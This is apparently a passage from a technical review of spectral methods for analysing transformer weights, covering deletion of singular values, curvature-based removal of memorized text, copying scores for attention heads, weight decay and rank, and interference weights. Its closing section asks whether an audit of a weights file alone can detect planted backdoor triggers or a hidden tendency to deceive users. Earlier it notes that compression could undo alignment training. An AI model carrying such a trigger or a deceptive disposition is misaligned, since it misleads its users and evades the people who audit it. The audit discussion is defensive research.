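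Groups with equal numbers of singular values can hold very different shares of the total squared singular values, so these results also need a baseline. In a square noise matrix, the same shape as Pythia's attention matrices, the largest tenth holds 31% of the total and the smallest tenth 0.08%. In a noise matrix with the four-to-one shape of Pythia's MLP matrices, the shares are about 19% and 3.3%. Shape alone would therefore make the smallest tenth matter much more in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, even if neither contained any learned structure.

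Shape cannot explain why the smallest tenth of an MLP matrix matters more than the middle ones. In four-to-one noise, a middle tenth holds about 8.4% of the total, two and a half times as much as the smallest. The explanation has to involve the inputs. Deleting direction k removes σₖ(vₖ·x)uₖ from the matrix's output, where x is the input vector, vₖ is the input direction and uₖ is the output direction. The average squared length of this change is

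σₖ² × the average of (vₖ·x)².

The size of a singular value does not determine how much the model depends on the corresponding direction. A direction with a singular value of 0.3 and inputs of average squared size 50 contributes 0.3² × 50 = 4.5 to the average squared size of the output, while one with a singular value of 1 and inputs of average squared size 1 contributes 1. The overlap measurements suggest that something like this happens in real models, since the smallest singular directions point along strong activation directions. The later layers could also be unusually sensitive to what these directions carry.

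Staats and colleagues suggest that an important direction can have a small singular value because a matrix can adjust how much an input direction counts by shrinking it relative to the others. For example, an MLP that receives one very strong signal and many weak ones may have to reduce the strong one so that it doesn't mask the rest. The reduced signal can still be large, and deleting the direction removes it altogether.

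### Even a random layer can be indispensable

Removing part of the spectrum can damage a model even when that part contains no learned information, as an experiment in the appendix of *Small Singular Values Matter* shows. Staats's group trained two small image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In one, they froze the first two weight matrices at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. This network reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for the fully trained one. They then deleted singular values from the first two matrices of each network until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen matrices did no better than random guessing.

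The frozen matrices contained no learned information. Deletion ruined the network because the later layers had learned to use the outputs of those random matrices. In a square random matrix, deleting the smallest singular values until 80% of their total sum is gone leaves about a tenth of the directions. The same deletion in a trained matrix can do little harm if what the network needs is concentrated in the matrix's strongest directions.

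Similarly, in a related test, deleting the smallest 20% of singular values had almost no effect on a classifier trained normally but clearly damaged one whose training kept its weights close to their random starting point. So the more a model resists deletion, the more learning there may be in the matrix.

Experiments that delete outliers also depend on locating the noise edge correctly. An analyst can estimate the noise from the median eigenvalue, which a few large outliers cannot distort. This works if the analyst divides it by the median that the Marchenko-Pastur law gives for a matrix of that shape, which is 0.65 for a square matrix. If the analyst instead divides by 1 + c, where c is the ratio of the shorter side to the longer one, the divisor for a square matrix is 2, so the estimated noise is a third of its true value and the edge falls from 4 to 1.31. An untrained 4,096-by-4,096 matrix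 would then appear to have about 1,290 outliers, accounting for 72% of the sum of its squared singular values. An untrained 1,024-by-4,096 matrix would appear to have about 140.

A control that deletes the same number of bulk values would not reveal the mistake. The bulk of the square matrix would hold only 28% of the total, so deleting 1,290 values from it would remove far less than deleting the 1,290 "outliers". The larger deletion would probably harm a network with frozen random layers much more, and the analyst could take this as proof that the outliers held what the network had learned. A better control would match the average change in the layer's output, given by the formula above. It would also include an untrained matrix of the same shape, to check that the detector finds no outliers there.

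### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a specific task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the variation between five random seeds, but deleting it after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. According to the final version of the study, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning. Deleting the largest tenth, before or after fine-tuning, brought accuracy close to random guessing.

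The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values and their vectors. But only a model that loses its small singular values before fine-tuning, rather than after, can use the fine-tuning to repair the damage. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the small directions became important during fine-tuning or were important all along and easy to replace. The Pythia results favour the second explanation at least in part, since the smallest tenth of the singular values in the MLP matrices already mattered in a model that had not been fine-tuned. A fairer test would give both models the same amount of training after the deletion.

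The small directions could have become important during fine-tuning without their singular values growing. Borodin and colleagues found that a new skill depended on the singular vectors, which suggests that fine-tuning could make a small direction useful by rotating it.

Staats's group also warns that compressing a model after alignment training, which teaches it to follow its developers' intentions, could undo that training. This warning is reasonable because compression methods often discard small singular values first. However, the experiment measured accuracy on reading questions and did not test whether a model lost any safety behaviour.

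### When deletion improves the answers

In 2023 Sharma, Ash and Misra, in *The Truth Is in There*, reported that deleting small singular values can improve a language model. Their method, LASER, replaces one weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its largest singular values. An experimenter tries many combinations of matrix type, layer and share of the rank to keep, and adopts the one that helps most on a set of validation questions.

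The main example is GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, tested on CounterFact, a collection of facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Reducing the rank of a single matrix raised the share of correct answers from 13.3% to 24.1% without further training. On questions the model already got right, its answers also became more consistent when the wording changed. Reducing the rank of matrices in several layers by different amounts raised accuracy to 29.2%.

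The benefit depended strongly on where Sharma and colleagues reduced the rank. Removing much of the rank of attention matrices did not harm performance, but improved it little. In the MLP matrices, reducing the rank hurt performance in early layers and improved it from around layer 20 of 27. The researchers could often remove well over 90% of a matrix's directions before performance suffered.

The improvement was mostly on facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. When LASER corrected an answer, the original model had usually produced a common word such as "the" or "of". To find out why, the researchers did the reverse experiment and kept only the small singular values. The model then produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language.

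Sharma and colleagues suggest that the large and small components give conflicting answers, and that the model outputs a kind of average. Suppose that the large components give "Dutch" a score of 3, "the" 2.5 and "French" 0, while the small components give "French" 3, "the" 2.5 and "Dutch" 0. "The" is not the top word in either set, but it has the highest total, with 5 against 3 for each of the others. If the small components are deleted, "Dutch" has the highest score. The example shows how a model can contain a correct answer that it does not give, although real layers do not add word scores this directly, because later layers process the result first.

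In this account, the small components contain learned information rather than random noise. If a component produces the name of another language in response to a question about a language, it encodes something about the question, possibly an association that helps with other prompts.

### How both results can hold

Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned their models before compressing them and found small singular values essential, while Sharma's group did no additional fine-tuning. This may explain part of the conflict, but other differences between the experiments seem at least as important.

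One difference between the studies is how they chose layers. Staats's group deleted the same part of the spectrum from every layer, including those where the deletion did harm, while Sharma's group searched for where it helped. With 27 layers, two MLP matrices per layer and the fifteen levels of reduction in their main analysis, Sharma's group had 810 possible single reductions to choose from. Accuracy also rose on held-out questions, so the gain was not a chance result of the search. But the gain shows only that some matrices contain small components that interfere with this task, which is little evidence about small singular values in general.

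The measures of success also differ, since perplexity covers every word of ordinary text and CounterFact tests one word per question. The results agree where the measures overlap. Removing the small components of GPT-J's MLP input matrix increased its perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 5.0, so those components did help with ordinary text. Common words make up much of that text. If the removal made the model less likely to predict "the", it could improve answers to factual questions while making predictions of ordinary text worse.

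*SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, builds on Staats's results to argue that directions with small singular values cannot be treated as pure noise. It also uses the standard theorem that deleting the smallest singular values produces a squared error in the matrix equal to the sum of their squares. This sum can be substantial in pretrained models because the singular values decline gradually instead of dropping to nearly zero. That is a good reason for caution in compression, but the error can also be substantial for a random matrix, which has nearly full rank too. The error in the weights also doesn't show how much the model's behaviour will change, because that depends on the inputs as well.

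In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and three colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire searched for edits that would stop a model from reciting its training text. One edit simply deleted the small singular values of the MLP in layer 21 of OLMo-2-7B, and it almost eliminated verbatim recitation. Similar operations can recover rare facts in one model and suppress memorized text in another, depending on which effect the experimenter searches for.

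### Ranking directions by curvature

The main method of Merullo and colleagues ranks directions in weight space by the curvature of the loss instead of by size. Curvature measures how fast the model's predictions get worse as its weights move away from their trained values along a given direction. The method builds on earlier work that linked memorized examples to this curvature.

Averaged over a large sample of text, memorization should lie in the flat directions of the loss, and mechanisms that many passages share should lie in the curved ones. When a model has memorized a single passage, a small change to the right weights can make it lose the passage, so the loss on that passage rises steeply. But each memorized passage depends on different weights, so its curvature contributes little to the average. Suppose that one passage in 10,000 has a curvature of 500 along some direction and the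 others have none. The average curvature is 0.05. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1, twenty times as high.

Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, since the number of entries grows with the square of the number of weights. The researchers use an approximation known as K-FAC, which works on one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the vectors a that enter W and the gradients g of the loss with respect to the vectors that leave it.
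2. Average the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
4. Write W as a sum of terms Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Rank the terms by λᵢμⱼ, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the others.

The product λᵢμⱼ estimates how much a change to W along uᵢvⱼᵀ affects the loss. Such a change matters only when the input has a component along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to the output along uᵢ. The eigenvalue μⱼ measures the average strength of the input component, and λᵢ measures the sensitivity. Multiplying them assumes that the input component and the sensitivity are roughly independent.

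For example, if G has eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3 and A has eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4, the four products are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. To keep at least 60% of the curvature, the method keeps the first two terms and deletes the other two, even if the deleted terms have the largest coefficients in W. Truncating the singular values does almost the opposite, because it depends only on the size of the weights and not on how the model uses them.

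Ranking directions by curvature separated memorized text from ordinary text more consistently than ranking them by singular value did. In one MLP layer of OLMo-2-7B, memorized text activated the flattest half of the curvature directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. The bands in between followed the same order. The singular directions showed no consistent order. In the last layer, memorized text activated the tenth with the largest singular values 26% more strongly, which contradicts the idea that memorization sits among the small singular values.

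### How far recitation fell

For the main test, Merullo's group collected passages that OLMo-2-7B had memorized from its training data, meaning that the model reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly when given the first 64. They used a separate set of famous quotations to test whether an edit also worked on a different kind of memorized text. The curvature edit changed two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. The group compared this edit with truncating singular values and with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off.

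| Edit of OLMo-2-7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Deleting small singular values worked about as well as the curvature edit in this model. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter version, which recited 28% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40% after deleting small singular values. But because the two methods performed similarly in the larger model, the fall in recitation is not by itself evidence for the theory of curvature.

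Exact recitation is also sensitive to small amounts of damage. If an edit left the model with a 93% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would complete only 3% of the 48-token passages. General damage could therefore produce much of the fall, and perplexity did rise by about 20%. The quotations are a better test because the model had to supply only their last eight tokens. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more and still left 60% of them intact, so damage of this size does not necessarily remove short memorized phrases. A random deletion that raised perplexity by the same amount would have been a more direct control.

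The strongest evidence comes from image classifiers, where the researchers knew exactly what the network had memorized. They assigned random labels to 10% of a vision transformer's training images. Before the edit, the trained model gave the memorized wrong label for 82% of these images and the true label for 10.5%.

| Edit of the vision transformer | Memorized wrong label | True label on the same images | Accuracy on new images |
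|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Small singular values | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

General damage cannot explain these results, because the edited networks recognized most of the mislabelled images correctly and did better on new images. The curvature edit clearly worked better than truncation here. But truncating the spectrum still removed most of the memorization without harming generalization, which gives some support to the link between low rank and general rules.

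The edits did not erase all of the memorized text. After the curvature edit, the longest match with that text rose from an average of 6.6 tokens to 13.3 when the researchers shifted the starting point of the prompts. They also expect that further training could bring memorized passages back.

### Arithmetic, facts and reasoning

Much of what a language model does is neither pure recitation nor pure reasoning, so Merullo and colleagues tested the model on a range of tasks before and after the curvature edit. The table shows some of the scores.

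| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Trivia, with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Following directions to see if they lead back to the start | 70.8% | 62.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% |

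The two trivia tests are the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in whether the model has to recall the answer. The model lost 4 points when it could read the answer and 13 when it could not. In a separate test of factual relations, accuracy barely changed on relations that were probably common in the training data, but fell by 78% of its original value on the rare relation between companies and their chief executives. In LASER, by contrast, deletion helped rare facts most. The models, layers and criteria all differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results, but rare facts evidently do not have a fixed place in a model's spectrum.

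Arithmetic declined more than recall. In one problem, the edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but it gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Performance on logical tasks generally held up better, with the direction-following task an exception.

The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it rarely uses on ordinary text. Merullo's group considers both explanations and cannot decide between them. The averaging argument would place both in the flat directions, because it depends on how many passages use a direction, not on what the direction does. A general rule for addition would look flat if few passages contained sums, and a memorized phrase would look curved if it appeared in a large share of the text. Curvature is therefore better described as separating widely shared computation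 from specialized computation, a distinction that only partly matches the one between rules and memorization.

The researchers tested arithmetic and recall only after the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet. We don't know whether truncating singular values, which suppressed recitation equally well, would have damaged these abilities in the same way.

### Why curvature needs data and gradients

This ranking can't be computed from the weights alone. A depends on the vectors that reach the layer, which depend on the text and all the earlier layers, and G depends on how the later layers turn the layer's output into predictions. The directions of W could therefore rank in opposite orders in two networks that share the same W, and their order within a single network could differ between legal documents and computer code.

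The method does not need labeled text, because the gradients can use answers drawn from the model's own predictions. But the sample of text must be representative. If it contained no arithmetic, the directions for arithmetic would look even flatter than they did here. To choose which layers to edit, Merullo and colleagues also used passages they already knew the model had memorized, both for the curvature edit and for the truncation of singular values.

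Rescaling the channels of a gated MLP, such as those in OLMo-2, can change its spectra without changing its function, and it also changes the curvature. Multiplying a channel of the up-projection by 10 and dividing the matching channel of the down-projection by 10 shrinks the gradient at that up-projection channel by a factor of 10 and its contribution to G by a factor of 100, so a direction could drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Multiplying each curvature λᵢμⱼ by the squared coefficient Cᵢⱼ² would largely correct for this when a direction lies along a single channel, because the coefficient grows by the same factor of 10. This product also estimates how much deleting the term would raise the loss.

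## Attention products: reading what a head does from its weights

Ranking directions by curvature requires text and gradients. Analyzing an attention head might require neither, because the head acts only through its query-key and value-output products, which anyone with the weights can compute. An analyst can check where each product sends its inputs and how strongly it stretches them.

### A score for copying

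Elhage and colleagues, who described these products in 2021, also proposed a weights-only test for one mechanism. A head copies if attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict that same token next. To measure this, they extended the value-output product so that it runs from tokens to tokens:

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E.

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, which holds the token vectors, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The entry of M in row j and column i is the amount by which full attention to token i raises the score of token j. For a copying head, M should have large positive entries on its diagonal.

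The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues of M divided by the sum of their absolute values, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The eigenvalues are the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv. Unlike the eigenvalues of MᵀM, they can be negative or complex, and they are called signed eigenvalues below. The numerator equals the sum of the diagonal of M, which is the total amount by which tokens raise their own scores.

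Three matrices for a vocabulary of three tokens show what the score adds. All three have singular values of 1, 1 and 1.

| What the matrix does | Signed eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Raises each token's own score | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Lowers each token's own score | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Raises the next token's score, in a circle | 1, −0.5 ± 0.87i | 0 |

The score can separate these cases because it compares input directions with output directions, and the singular values don't contain that information. Reversing the sign of W_O reverses the score but leaves every singular value unchanged. Random weights are equally likely to have either sign, so heads with random weights score zero on average. For a random 64-by-64 matrix with independent entries, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.02, so even a modest positive score in a trained head is far above what random weights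 typically produce.

In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that ten were clearly copying, which agreed with their inspection of the individual entries. In a two-layer model, they applied the same score to query-key circuits, where a positive value means the head looks for matching tokens. The heads that scored high on both copying and matching were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This result is much closer to identifying a mechanism than any result from singular values alone.

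The score is an average, as they warned. The matrix with rows (3, 2) and (−2, −1) has two eigenvalues of 1, so its score is perfect, but its second token lowers its own logit by 1. The sum also counts rare tokens as much as common ones. In a deep model, most heads read vectors that earlier layers have changed, so W_E no longer describes their inputs.

Signed eigenvalues and singular values differ considerably in real heads. They have the same sizes only when a matrix's input and output directions are the same up to sign, or when the matrix rotates among them. *SAKI-RoPE* (2026) compares the two for the matrices that set the attention scores in all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. It groups the signed eigenvalues by size and finds that connections between the groups account for half of the total squared singular values, so the signed eigenvalues can account for at most the other half.

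### What surveys of query-key spectra found

Surveys of whole models have mostly used singular values. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, the unfinished blog post discussed earlier, covers GPT-2, the Pythia models, Llama and Mistral. It found participation ratios close to the noise value in GPT-2 and lower ones in larger models. It also found that heads within a layer vary widely. In GPT-2's first layer, some heads have one or two eigenvalues far above the rest, while others look almost untrained.

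The model families also differ in ways that have little to do with mechanisms. The entries of the products in Llama and Mistral differ in size by a factor of roughly five to ten, which the post attributes to different conventions for normalizing attention. This makes the largest eigenvalues hard to compare but doesn't affect participation ratios. In GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models, the largest eigenvalue can be millions of times the smallest nonzero one. The post does not determine whether the directions with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues are unused or a numerical artifact.

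A flat spectrum need not make attention diffuse, nor must a concentrated one be a sign of specialization, though the post suggests both. Suppose a model marks each position p with the cosine and sine of ωp at 32 frequencies ω, which gives 64 numbers, and the query-key product rotates each cosine-sine pair back by one position. The score between positions p and q is then the sum of cos(ω(p − 1 − q)) over the frequencies, which is highest when q is the previous position. Multiplying the product by a large enough constant makes the attention as sharp as desired. But the product is still a rotation times a constant, so all 64 singular values are equal and the participation ratio is 64, the maximum for a head of this size.

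This head does only one job, yet its spectrum is perfectly flat, which contradicts the claim in Mechanistic Validity's guide that a head with a single job should have one or two dominant singular values. A head that sends nearly all its attention to the first token, whatever the text, needs only one dominant singular value.

Another informal analysis sorted the heads of the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by the shapes of their query-key spectra. It divided each head's eigenvalues by their average, made a histogram, and grouped the histograms into six clusters with k-means. The average spectrum of each cluster was close to a gamma distribution, which has one parameter for shape and one for scale.

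The clusters are weaker evidence of distinct types than they seem, because k-means returns six clusters when set to six, even if the data contain no natural groups. A gamma distribution with mean 1 has only one free parameter, its shape a, and its normalized participation ratio is a/(a + 1). If the fits are good, the clusters are mostly six steps along a single scale from concentrated to flat.

Neither analysis tied a group of heads to a known function. The Qwen3 analysis proposed doing so as a next step, and the blog post leaves the question open. An obvious test would be to check whether heads whose functions are known from experiments, such as induction heads, share a spectral shape that other heads lack.

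### Weight decay can lower the rank by itself

Even a reliable difference in rank between heads or models might come from the training recipe. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, analyzed what happens when weight decay acts on two matrices that the model only uses as a product. Write the product as ABᵀ, with A = W_Qᵀ and B = W_Kᵀ for the query-key case. Then

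‖ABᵀ‖\* ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and ‖ABᵀ‖\* is the nuclear norm of ABᵀ, the sum of its singular values. The first inequality is a form of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean.

Weight decay pushes down the right-hand side. If AᵀA = BᵀB, the two sides are equal, so weight decay also pushes down the sum of the product's singular values. Training brings AᵀA and BᵀB together because the gradient of the task loss changes both by the same amount, leaving their difference unchanged, while weight decay shrinks that difference. With weight decay of strength λ and very small training steps, the difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). Kobayashi and colleagues therefore expect the pressure toward low rank to begin long before training converges.

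This pressure can remove weak directions completely, as in the attention theory of Boncoraglio and colleagues. In the simplest case that Kobayashi's group analyzed, a linear network is trained to match a target matrix, and its inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. The table shows the solutions for a target with five singular values and λ = 0.5.

| Matrix | Singular values | Participation ratio |
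|---|---|---|
| Target | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.09 |
| Learned as one matrix | 0.67, 0.53, 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 | 3.09 |
| Learned as a product of two | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.73 |

The two learned cases have the same task and weight decay, and differ only in that the second network is written as a product. An analyst who compared their spectra might wrongly conclude that the second network had found a simpler rule.

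Kobayashi's group measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. They varied weight decay only on the attention layers. More weight decay lowered the rank of both products in a two-layer transformer trained on a recall task, in an image classifier, and in language models with 125 million parameters. Llama 2, which they did not train, met the condition for the two penalties to agree. In its seven-billion-parameter version, the nuclear norm and the weight-decay term almost coincided in every head.

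Large changes in rank hardly affected the quality of the language models. With weight decay of 0.1 on the MLPs, perplexity stayed between 11.67 and 11.72 as the weight decay on the attention layers rose from 0 to 0.25. Changing the weight decay on the MLPs affected perplexity much more.

The theory predicts the kind of pressure but not its strength relative to the task. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the test on one-billion-parameter models with the OLMo 2 design. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, both products stayed close to full rank. Raising it to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key products but left the value-output products nearly full rank. In Llama-style models, the value-output rank barely changed at weight decays up to 1.0, then collapsed at higher values, along with performance. So the usual setting does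 not guarantee low rank, and the two products in a head can respond very differently to weight decay.

Full rank isn't evidence of learning either. By the 95% measure, a product of random matrices with GPT-2's dimensions needs about 60 of its 64 directions, so a trained product near full rank is also near the value for random matrices.

Han and colleagues suggest that a low-rank query-key product might keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. Models trained with stronger weight decay overfit less and usually learned new tasks better when fine-tuned. When the researchers trained a model for longer, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased its validation loss from 2.61 to 2.71 but still improved its results after fine-tuning. Weight decay also affects every other matrix, so these experiments cannot show whether the lower rank contributed. Larger public models have more concentrated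 query-key products, but the survey that found this did not control for weight decay or learning rate, so size may not be the cause.

### Architecture changes the same statistics

The design of the attention layer can also matter. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, trained Llama-style models with 130 million parameters, using either standard attention or one of two versions of multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing queries and keys. In the "decoupled" version, all heads share one set of position-dependent coordinates.

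| | Standard | Latent, not decoupled | Latent, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | about 12 | about 45 | about 5 |
| Share of total in outliers | about 70% | about 70% | below 30% |
| Perplexity | 26.89 | 27.72 | 26.86 |

The standard and decoupled models predicted text equally well, although their spectra looked very different. A threshold calibrated on one design would therefore mislead an analyst who applied it to the other.

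The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because Jha and Reagen computed W_Q W_Kᵀ for a whole layer instead of the products that individual heads use. The whole-layer matrix also pairs one head's query dimensions with another head's key dimensions, and a rescaling can change its singular values without changing any head's behaviour.

They also took the noise edge from the Marchenko-Pastur law for a single matrix. For standard attention this edge is 4, but the squared singular values of a product of two square random matrices extend to 6.75. About 6% of these values lie above 4 and make up about 31% of the sum, so an untrained layer scaled to match the law would already appear to have dozens of outliers. Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The compressed products reportedly pass through 32 dimensions, which limits their rank to 32, yet one version has a reported stable rank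 of 45.

### Reading singular vectors as lists of tokens

Some researchers look at a head's singular vectors, because singular values cannot show what the head responds to or writes. An informal 2022 study of GPT-2 medium did this for value-output products. The output singular vectors have the same number of dimensions as the model's token vectors, so multiplying one by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token. The researchers listed the highest-scoring tokens.

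Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one late head, different directions corresponded to recordings, newspapers and social media. In another, a single direction had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Deleting a "fire" direction lowered the probability of "fire" in a sentence where the word fit more than deleting other directions did. However, edits to one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The method did not work for query-key products, possibly because many heads attend based on position or grammatical patterns instead of topics.

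As a control, the researchers applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This rules out the possibility that any direction produces a coherent list, but it doesn't show that singular vectors are special, because a head writes to only 64 dimensions and other directions within that space might produce equally coherent lists. Random rotations within the space would test this.

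Rotation is also a concern because singular vectors are poorly defined when their singular values are close together. If two singular values are equal, rotating their vectors by any angle within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. In most of GPT-2's query-key products, the largest singular value is only about twice the smallest, so neighbouring values among the 64 typically differ by about 1%. A small change to the weights can then mix neighbouring vectors, even though the space they span hardly changes.

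### Do a head's features lie along its singular vectors?

Evidence that models use singular vectors would be a better reason to trust them. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, began by looking for it in an artificial model where they could directly observe the features (the directions that represent concepts). Each token vector was a sum of features. The model had to identify which features were present, and an attention head had to respond when one chosen feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token.

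With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one pair that mattered to the head, the strongest pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs that mattered, all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the importance of the pairs. This is surprising because singular vectors must be perpendicular and features need not be. The researchers argue that the attention task draws the singular vectors toward the features, while the recovery task makes the important features perpendicular so that they interfere less. They proved that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions and only one pair matters.

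Nobody knows the true features of a real language model in advance, so they tested a consequence. A head's score for two tokens is a sum over its singular directions:

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ = Σ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ).

If features lie along singular vectors, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate. Franco and colleagues examined heads in Pythia-160M that earlier research had linked to working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. After training, one to four terms typically accounted for how much more strongly a head scored the chosen token than the others. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

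The small count is weaker evidence than it seems. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and positive and negative terms partly cancel in the total, which makes it easier to reach. For 64 independent random terms whose sum is positive, the three largest are typically enough to reach the total.

A more informative test was to rotate the singular vectors at random while keeping all the singular values. The contributions were then no longer concentrated in a few directions, so low rank alone cannot explain the concentration. But the rotation also changes the attention scores the head computes. A stricter control would keep the original product and write the same score as a sum over a different set of perpendicular directions. If that sum needed many more terms, the concentration would be specific to the singular vectors.

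In several heads, the largest contributions came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. As in the deletion experiments, a direction with a small singular value can matter when the inputs are large along it. An analyst who kept only the directions with the largest singular values might discard the ones the head was using.

### Strong connections that do not help the model

The opposite mistake is to assume that a strong connection must do something useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied its matrices together to get 331 million direct connections, or "virtual weights", between interpretable units: tokens, positions, output scores, and 4,096 features that a second network had learned to extract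 from the MLP.

Many of these connections arise because the model represents 4,096 tokens with vectors of only 256 entries. These vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so raising one token's score also changes the scores of others. Even among 4,096 random unit vectors with 256 entries, the best match for a given unit vector would have a dot product of about 0.23 with it. Training can reduce such accidental connections where they do harm, but removing those that rarely matter would do little to improve the model.

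One example is the token "IN" inside a capitalized word. Its strongest direct connection is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Training doesn't remove it because other parts of the model almost always give "utions" a low score in the contexts where "IN" appears.

To separate useful connections from interference, the researchers measured two quantities. Effectiveness is the estimated effect of a connection on the model's predictions. For a connection of strength w from an input with activity s to an output token with probability p, it is

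½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p).

Strength is only one part of this formula. Suppose one connection has strength 1 and leads to a token with probability 0.1, while another has strength 3 and leads to a token with probability 0.00001. If the inputs are equally active, the weaker connection is about 1,000 times as effective. The second quantity, helpfulness, is how much removing the connection raises the model's loss on average, and it can be negative.

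Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength. Effectiveness was a better predictor of whether a connection helped, because the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. At every level tested, removing the least effective connections raised the loss much less than removing those with the smallest weights. But many connections of moderate effectiveness were harmful, and in a random sample of all connections, fewer than half helped on average.

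These findings concern single connections, but a singular direction combines a great many of them, and a sum can be more reliable than the individual connections in it. In the copying score, for example, accidental connections on the diagonal partly cancel if they are as often positive as negative. A list of a direction's top tokens doesn't benefit from this cancellation, because it selects the largest entries, where a large accidental connection would appear. Strong connections can still be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the strongest connections were helpful and led to Chinese punctuation and to the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters.

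Separate paths through the model can also cancel each other. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct connections come from positions in the text, but the attention heads carry position information to the same feature with nearly the opposite effect. The two add up to a roughly constant amount, so the direct connections alone would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks how far the text has advanced. The direct connection from the line-break token is unremarkable in size, and its role becomes clear only in comparison with other whitespace tokens, whose strong negative connections cancel the signal that attention brings from the surrounding code.

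## Can an audit rest on weights alone?

Researchers who study attention heads usually know where a model came from and can run it on any text they like. An auditor may have nothing but a file of weights. Whether the file is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know:

- Is the checkpoint overfit?
- Did someone fine-tune it, and on what?
- Does it contain a planted trigger, a phrase or pattern that switches on hidden behaviour?
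- Does it have a harmful disposition that needs no trigger, such as a tendency to deceive its users?

To validate a test, researchers need models for which they already know the answer. For overfitting, they can use small networks that they trained to memorize or overfit. The label-noise detector and the outlier count in shuffled matrices both worked on some of these networks. No such check exists for the outliers in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Fine-tuning is easier to check when the base model and some of the training data are public.

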